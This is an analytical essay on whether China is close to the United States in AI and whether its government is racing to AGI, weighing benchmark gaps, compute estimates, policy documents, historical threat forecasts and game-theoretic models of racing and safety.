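People who warn that China could win the AI race usually claim both that Chinese AI is close to American AI and that China's government is trying to reach AGI first. Either claim can be true without the other. Chinese companies could match American ones by making useful products without a state plan for AGI, and China's government could want AGI badly while its companies fell further behind. Test scores and chip counts are evidence for the first claim, but the second needs evidence about what China's leaders want and are paying for.

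### The gap in months

The most quoted measure of how close China is to the United States is the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. To calculate it, a researcher takes a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finds when an American model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models. The best of these on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind.

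Even this simple figure depends on the date chosen. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because nobody released a better open model. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and counting from that date gives a gap of 52 days. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which none of these figures can reflect.

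The choice of tests matters even more. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI (2026) put the gap at eight months on its own tests.

The individual scores help explain the difference. DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition maths problems (97 per cent against 100) and advanced science questions (90 per cent against 96). It was much further behind on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language (44 per cent against 78) and on a set of hacking challenges (32 per cent against 71).

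To combine the test results, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model's probability of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. Tasks that are easy for both models do little to separate them, because both nearly always solve them. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, which gives it roughly 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

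CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key element in efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI", so CAISI had some reason to welcome a poor result for DeepSeek. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

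The gap also varies by skill. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind overall. In September, it put them about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, gave Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for hacking and related skills, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

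Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the same skills. In July, AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Its December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had "broadly held". A steady gap does little to protect a hospital from hackers, because an attacker who downloads a Chinese model as good as June's best American model can do whatever that American model could, however far American models have advanced since.

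At the other extreme, Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual AI Index, concluded that the gap in model performance "has effectively closed". Its evidence includes Arena, the leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 there and Alibaba's 1,449. On the usual formula for such ratings, this means that users would prefer the American answer about 58 per cent of the time. That is close, but as with easy multiple-choice tests, it doesn't show that the models are equally close at difficult research. (Percentage leads on Arena mean little in any case, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink them without changing a single vote.)

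### Compute and chips

China looks much further behind on measures of hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

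Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the true share could be from about 3 to 12 per cent. They searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects the site growing to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

But a comparison of single sites leaves out the computing power a country has elsewhere, including what it rents abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that remote access to foreign data centres gives China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026. That is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2. The US moved to cut off this access in November, so the figure may fall. Nobody outside China has a firm total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China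 Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies must check who their customers are.

Measuring chip output avoids the problem of counting data centres, but estimates differ widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei makes have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies that Huawei started at less than 0.5%. The two estimates may cover different years or use different counting methods. The Council's article also argues for keeping export controls, which is a reason to check its lower estimate first.

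Someone can use Epoch AI's forecasts to claim either that Huawei is catching up with Nvidia fast or that it is falling behind, depending on which forecast they quote. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

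Figures for Huawei's chip output also leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, and they don't show how well a company uses the chips it has. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, a Chinese company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, though that doesn't show the model is good.

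### Investment and adoption

American investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion from Chinese investors, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. CIW warns that China's state investment funds complicate the comparison. Companies' spending on their own data centres also complicates it. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is several times the private investment in all of China's AI companies in a year.

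State plans could be larger still. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports $532 billion of planned investment in computing over five years, or about $106 billion a year. This figure comes from a small trade site and describes a plan, so it is much weaker evidence than money already spent. But it shows how much the answer can change when more than private investment is counted. Future investment also depends on sales. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, and that predictions that China will "assuredly catch us" spread because they are simple.

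China does best on measures of industrial use. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's account of the AI Index, and Fortune notes that it also leads in AI patents and publications. These are imperfect measures of AI adoption. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, and American patents still receive more than half of all citations from later patents. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's abundant electricity as a way to narrow the gap, though electricity helps only if China also has the chips to use it.

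Price is a better indicator of who might win customers. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A bank that wants to summarise letters may care more about price than about an eight-month gap on the hardest tasks.

### "Neck and neck" or "far behind"

A speaker can use true reports published within a month of each other to argue either that Chinese AI is far behind or that it has nearly caught up. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on 24 July that Moonshot's model scored 32.2 per cent on a set of tests where leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Three weeks later, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) described GLM-5.3 as close to its American rivals.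 The two articles were about different models, but a politician could quote either as news about "Chinese AI".

| Month in 2026 | To make China sound close | To make China sound far behind |
|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 is two months behind on DeepSeek's chosen tests | The same model is eight months behind on CAISI's |
| July | AISI finds the cyber gap down to 4–7 months | Kimi K3 scores 32.2% on cyber tests, against an American average of 76.2% |
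| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55 on a general index, and the leader 58 | The best open model is 6–7 months behind on cyber |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out | Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 |

The October score was newsworthy because, as Willison notes, it put Kimi ahead of the OpenAI and Google models he lists and closer to the frontier than any previous open or soon-to-be-open model. Epoch's cyber estimate was also sound. A reader who sees one of these figures in a speech should ask which contest the speaker is describing. General scores and prices are relevant to selling AI services, while hard private tests and compute are more relevant to who might reach AGI first. None of these figures shows how well an army uses its models.

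A fair summary for the end of 2026 is that the best public Chinese models are two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test, while China's largest data centres are at most about a tenth the size of the largest American one. "Neck and neck" is defensible for ordinary chatbot use but not for compute, where "far behind" is defensible. "Far behind" is misleading, however, about models that anyone can download.

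### What Chinese documents say

The document that American officials cite most often is the State Council's 2017 plan for a "new generation" of AI. It aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. It also aimed for core AI businesses to be worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030. It is therefore correct to say that China has an official plan to lead the world in AI. But this is an ambition for science and industry, and the plan sets no date for AGI and doesn't describe a final victory over anyone.

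China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 focuses on using AI. It directs ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and sets a target of more than 90 per cent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent purposes are to support economic growth and cope with an ageing population.

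The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention AGI, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any approach. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can suggest a technology with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

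A reader shouldn't dismiss the phrase as a slip, however. The Communist Party's Politburo had already called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023, and the city of Beijing supports an institute with "General Artificial Intelligence" in its name. Chinese leaders know about AGI and are spending some money on it. But supporting AGI research isn't the same as racing to get AGI first. A government can fund fusion research, for example, without trying to beat every other country to a working power station.

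### What Chinese laboratories want

Several Chinese companies are much more explicit about AGI than their government is. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Like Sam Altman, these executives have investors and officials to impress, so their statements need the same checks as his. Still, it would be wrong to say that nobody in China is trying to build AGI.

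Transformer argues that Chinese laboratories invest a fraction of what Western ones do, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is one of China's smaller AI companies. Alibaba plans to spend about four times what Microsoft invested in OpenAI, although American technology companies now spend far more than either sum.

The dominant American view is that more compute and larger language models will lead to AGI, but Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing institute, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Their view is probably partly sincere scientific disagreement and partly a convenient theory for a country with fewer chips and more factories. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese technology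 leaders publicly played down their chances of overtaking the United States. This is some evidence that they don't expect to reach AGI first, though companies that want more support have a reason to emphasise their difficulties.

### Is China's government racing to AGI?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues against the idea that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. He can accept that the two countries are rivals and that Chinese companies are good at AI. He also fears that repeating this idea could make it true, because the Chinese government might start racing in response to what it reads about an American race for dominance.

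Some evidence supports that fear. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to resist such rules, but one would expect the line to have this kind of effect.

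The best evidence against a state race is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which Transformer calls necessary for a serious state project to build AGI as Silicon Valley understands it. Public documents alone couldn't establish this, since nobody reading American government publications in 1943 would have found the Manhattan Project. But analysts who can estimate Horinger's capacity from its cooling towers would have a good chance of noticing a site ten times as large. They might still miss a project that used many smaller sites or rented sites abroad.

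Chinese companies also keep giving their best models away. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so anyone in the United States could download them. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would have a strong reason to stop such releases. It might allow them for a while to win foreign users, but at considerable risk.

Those who think that a state race exists, or soon may, can point to developments since mid-2026. In September, Hart reported that China's industry ministry wanted 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, roughly equal to 5 to 10 million H100s, depending on which numerical precision the ministry means. Hart also describes a reported plan by DeepSeek, whose declared aim is AGI, to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye think about 113,000 older chips are running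 at Horinger.

These reports suggest that China is serious about compute, but they fit the AI+ Initiative as well as they fit a state race to AGI. Running AI agents in every factory and hospital would take an enormous amount of computing capacity. The DeepSeek plan is the more relevant of the two because it would concentrate many chips in one laboratory. It would be good evidence of a state race if the government paid for it, chose the laboratory and told the laboratory to pursue AGI.

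The pressure to treat AI as a matter of national security is also growing. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) describes how Washington and American laboratories moved in November to block China's access to smuggled and rented chips and the copying of American models, leaving Huawei at the centre of China's AI effort. Chinese models can now also do serious damage if misused. Axios reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Beijing could change its policy quickly if it came to see such models as strategic weapons, and the wording of the Five-Year Plan would allow it to.

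On the evidence up to December 2026, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the Chinese state is supporting AI on a very large scale while keeping its options open on AGI. This is not enough to show that the state is racing to build it first. Better evidence would include an order to stop releasing the best models, a merger of leading laboratories under state control, or the transfer of most of the country's best chips to a single project. Anyone who says the race is certain should be able to name such evidence.

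### Earlier warnings about rivals

Americans have often had to judge a rival's strength and aims from incomplete information. The fear of a German bomb was mistaken by 1944, and several, though not all, of the later warnings about the Soviet Union and Japan were also wrong.

| Warning | Forecast | What happened | Who gained from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1955–57 | Up to 800 Soviet long-range bombers by 1960 | Fewer than 200 | The US Air Force and bomber makers |
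| Missile gap, 1957–61 | 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960, perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four launchers in 1961 | The Air Force, missile makers, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Japan would lead the world in intelligent computers | The project met few of its hopes and had little commercial effect | Computer scientists, start-ups and research agencies |
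| Japanese memory chips, around 1980 | Japan would overtake American chip makers | It did so by 1986 | American chip makers |

The belief in a bomber gap began in July 1955, when the Soviet air force flew its new bombers over an airfield near Moscow, apparently sending some of the same aircraft round twice so that foreign observers would overcount. American analysts then based their estimates on how many bombers Soviet factories could produce. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force more than $900 million that President Eisenhower hadn't requested, before photographs from U-2 spy planes showed that the Soviet Union hadn't built the bombers that analysts had expected.

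The missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. According to an official estimate of August 1958, the Soviet Union was technically and industrially capable of having 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Politicians and journalists often repeated this estimate of what the Soviets could build as a forecast of what they would build. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

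In June 1961 the main American intelligence estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles and bombers, thought there were at least 120. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought there were no more than a few. The Army and Navy were right, although they had just as clear an interest in the answer as the Air Force. Satellite photographs settled the matter that September, when analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

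The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union expanded its own force during the 1960s and overtook the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles around 1970. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet expansion was a response to the American build-up, but the sequence resembles the one Ó hÉigeartaigh fears for AI, in which a mistaken belief that a race is under way helps to start one.

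Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer comparison with AI. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry started a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason with knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold this kind of AI. The Pentagon's research agency soon began its own programme, which it expected to cost about $1 billion, and Britain and the European Community funded others. The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million on specialised machines that ordinary computers overtook.

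The warning about Japan's aims was correct, because Japan had a public, state-funded programme to lead the world in AI. The mistake was to assume that a government with an ambitious plan would succeed. No one has shown that China has a comparable programme for AGI. If Beijing announced one, people would still have to ask whether it had the chips, the researchers and the right technical approach.

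The warning about Japanese memory chips came at nearly the same time and turned out to be right. American manufacturers complained from the late 1970s that Japanese companies, with help from their government, were taking the market. Intel stopped making standard memory chips in 1985, and by 1986 Japan had passed the United States in worldwide chip sales. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in saying so, and they obtained a trade agreement and federal money for a research consortium. What distinguished their claim from the missile gap was the evidence. They could point to falling prices and lost customers, while the missile forecasts relied on what Soviet factories might do. (Predictions that Japan would stay ahead did less well, since American companies regained the lead in 1993.)

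The four cases suggest giving more weight to what a rival has already built or sold than to what it could build. For China, this means trusting test results and chip counts more than forecasts of what Beijing would do if it decided to race. Four cases are too few to show how often warnings about a rival are right, and the famous ones may be famous because they were wrong.

Analysts can also underestimate how soon a rival will succeed. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, using a design its spies had taken from Los Alamos. A forecast based only on what China's laboratories can invent themselves could be wrong in the same way if those laboratories obtained the methods or weights of a leading American model.

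## Testing whether the policy follows from the race

Even if the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI, it isn't obvious whether the United States should sell chips to China or withhold them, or whether it should speed up its own developers or slow them down. People who agree that there is a race disagree about these policies, and their positions on chip sales are far apart.

### Selling chips or withholding them

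The Biden administration withheld chips from China to win the race. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls on advanced AI chips, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Anthropic reasons the same way, because it considers chips China's main weakness.

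Nvidia and David Sacks argued that selling chips to China would help the United States win the race. In their view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation of American chips. A ban would leave Huawei a huge market with no foreign competition. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent since Biden took office.

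Both sides cited DeepSeek's R1 model. Opponents of the controls said that Chinese engineers had nearly matched American models despite the restrictions, or even because scarcity had forced them to be efficient. Dario Amodei replied that R1 was in line with the usual fall in costs and made the controls "even more existentially important". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which supported Amodei's case. Liang had a reason to complain about the ban, but admitting to a chip shortage could have put off recruits.

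R1 couldn't settle the dispute because each side could explain it. A more important disagreement is about how long the competition will last. If AI powerful enough to decide it arrives in two or three years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in eight years will be too late to matter, and withholding chips makes sense. If the competition lasts for decades, the case for keeping Chinese customers is much stronger. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different contests, one for AGI and the other for market share.

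More recent evidence weakens part of each argument. The H200, which Trump cleared for sale in December 2025, is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it while China tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Licensed sales can't keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia if those developers buy few of its chips. The Chinese government may be discouraging orders to protect its own chipmakers, in which case the shift to Chinese chips will continue whatever the US decides.

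China had also obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. In PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026), Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. PBS News reported that three days later the administration announced restrictions on overseas data centres and measures against smuggling. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) predicted that the pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Nvidia makes the same argument, and China gains if Americans believe it. Bessent said Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", which supports the controls, but he was defending the policy at the time.

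### The reversal test

In the reversal test, a reader checks whether an author would recommend the same policy if the facts about the race were the opposite. If so, the author's reason for the policy is something other than the race, even if most of the text is about China.

Readers usually have to guess whether someone would recommend the same policy if China seemed closer or further behind. In the chip dispute they can check, because DeepSeek's R1 abruptly changed how close China seemed to be. Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic changed its recommendation. A week before R1's release, Nvidia attacked Biden's diffusion rule on the ground that it would squander an American advantage. Four months after the release, its CEO, Jensen Huang, argued against controls, saying they had failed to hold China back. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for controls before R1 to build a lead and after R1 to protect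 it.

The case for light regulation doesn't follow from the race either, since both China's strength and its weakness have been used to justify having fewer rules. In January 2025 David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's AI order by pointing to how well DeepSeek was doing. In May 2026 Trump put off signing the cybersecurity order because the United States was "leading everybody".

The same test applies to critics of racing. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they advise the United States to avoid provoking it. They would probably advise restraint even if China were already racing, because they also warn about war and loss of control. China's intentions affect how urgent their advice is and what form it should take, but seem to have little effect on whether they recommend restraint.

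A policy can fail the reversal test and still be right. Protecting AI companies from theft is sensible whether China is two months behind or two years. But its supporters should then argue for it on grounds that don't depend on the gap, and readers don't need to know which estimate of the gap is correct. An author can also pass the test by supporting the same policy to a different degree when the gap changes. Amodei passes in this respect, because he would slow AI development only as far as the American lead allows, so he would slow it less if the lead were shorter.

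### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first circulated in 2013 and is the best-known mathematical model of how racing affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

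Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by dropping to just under *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will therefore hold back as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to

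*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader takes as much care as it can without being overtaken, so its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Some examples:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0% |

In this model, a larger lead makes the winner safer, as supporters of export controls expect, and so does less enmity, as supporters of diplomacy expect. But one policy can change both. Suppose chip controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the resentment they cause raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. Controls reduce the danger in the model only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

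Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can too. With two teams, complete enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to about 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that learn their capabilities are close cut their precautions sharply. With five teams and no knowledge of any team's capability, it is 80 per cent.

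These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although some safety work makes a product better. The model also assumes a single moment of victory, which critics of the finish line idea deny. It counts only the winner's precautions, but the team that comes second plans to be less careful, so the danger would be greater than the model calculates if that team's AI could also cause a disaster.

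Later models relax some of these assumptions. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and three colleagues, lets developers compete over many rounds, choosing each time between safe and unsafe methods. In a short race, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, which is a reason to regulate them. In a long race, society gains from more risk-taking under some conditions, and strict rules would then do harm. In this model, therefore, the claim that the race will be decided within a few years is a reason for regulation, though speakers who make that claim usually draw the opposite conclusion.

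In *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022), Robert Trager and colleagues examined what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve. Developers may respond by pushing performance further, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster, and this can cancel some or even all of the safety benefit. Better safety techniques are still worth having, but anyone who relies on them to make a race safe has to explain why competitors would not use them to go faster.

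### The "Manhattan Trap" and the case for a lead

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence for national security would undermine that security. Supporters want to race mainly because they believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If they are right, a rival about to lose has a strong motive to attack first, hurried developers may lose control of something extremely powerful, and whoever does control it could escape democratic checks. These dangers grow with the size of the advantage.

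This is a good way to argue because a supporter of racing can't reply that superintelligence is a fantasy. Rendall and colleagues add detail on how a war might begin. A race would push armed forces to automate decisions, perhaps including those about nuclear weapons, and a state losing ground might find this especially tempting. (The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, "Dead Hand", to retaliate if its leaders were killed.) Secret cyberattacks could also leave a country unaware of how weak it had become, so that both sides went to war expecting to win.

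Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The confidence a country needs depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. In an example with invented numbers, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If holding back alone is a catastrophe worth −3, the required confidence rises to 80 per cent.

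The argument therefore depends on inspection more than its title suggests. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could help monitor agreements. But a government can't tell from satellite images what is being trained in a data centre. Without a way to check what others are training, a country might still join a race even if it accepts everything Katzke and Futerman say about the dangers.

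Leopold Aschenbrenner and Amodei make the main opposing argument, that a lead gives the leader time for safety work. The formula Δ/*e* also implies this. The argument works only if the lead is longer than the safety work takes, and the leader notices that it should slow down and then does so.

The last condition is hard to meet because no single company controls the American lead. Suppose the leading American company is 10 days ahead of its closest American rival and 90 days ahead of the best Chinese developer. The United States could lose 80 days and stay ahead of China, but the leading company could lose only 9 and stay in first place. So a national lead improves safety only if something makes American companies slow down together, such as a law or an agreement. Some people use the race with China to argue both for a longer lead and against any such rule, which would leave companies without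 a way to use the extra time for safety.

There is some evidence that companies will slow down voluntarily. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman cut back OpenAI's development for a time in September 2026, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Anthropic then put off training its next model. Both delays were short and followed a summer of alarming incidents.

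### How much of the lead does a delay cost?

Anthropic's delay was at least six weeks, or 42 days. At the beginning of December the best open Chinese model was about 90 days behind the American frontier. If each day of delay takes a day off the lead, a 42-day delay shortens it by 47 per cent. Someone who opposed the delay could truthfully say that it risked giving away nearly half of the American lead.

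In contrast, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors don't have to wait for it.

The two percentages differ by a factor of about 14. However, the 90 days are a past gap between publicly available models, measured by their scores on general tests, while the two to three days are a forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Dividing one by the other assumes they are comparable, and they may not be. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. Even the full 42 days would be only 20 to 23 per cent of that gap.

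The calculation also assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American ones, a delay in America slows them down too. Suppose they lose half a day for each day that American developers lose. A 42-day delay across the whole American industry would then shorten the lead by 21 days, or 23 per cent. If Chinese developers only copied, always staying 90 days behind, the delay wouldn't shorten the lead.

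The low estimate is also a problem for supporters of the delay. If the delay postpones danger by only two or three days, the world gets only that much extra time to prepare. The benefit would then have to come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Amodei says the company will use them to improve security and alignment, so the delay should be judged by whether those improve.

### Does race talk create the race?

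Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), made an early argument that talking about a race is itself dangerous. They distinguished the risks of the language from those of an actual race. They argued that even if nobody is racing, the language can encourage people to neglect safety, discourage open discussion, and start a race.

Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that comes true because people act on it. In their account, the belief sets off a security dilemma, and each round of spending becomes evidence that the race was real. They add that the idea gives companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

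American talk of a race could plausibly lead China to speed up its AI development, but it is hard to show that this has happened. One would have to separate the effect of what Americans said from the effects of what they built, what they banned and what China wanted anyway.

Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai that the opening of Trump's AI Action Plan had made life harder for Chinese supporters of safety rules. That is some direct evidence that American race language affects China, though it concerns safety rules more than speed. The origins of China's 2017 plan point the other way, since it came before most of the American talk of an AI race. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that year that AlphaGo, a program built by American-owned DeepMind, had made a profound impression on politicians by beating the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The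 victory seems to have alarmed Beijing without anyone in Washington announcing a race.

China has also responded to American policies. In May 2024, 19 months after the first AI chip controls, it set up its largest state investment fund for semiconductors yet, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Even so, it is uncertain whether the controls prompted the fund, because China had created similar ones in 2014 and 2019. Race talk may have contributed to China's response by helping to get the controls adopted. In that case, announcing the same controls in milder language would not have changed the response much.

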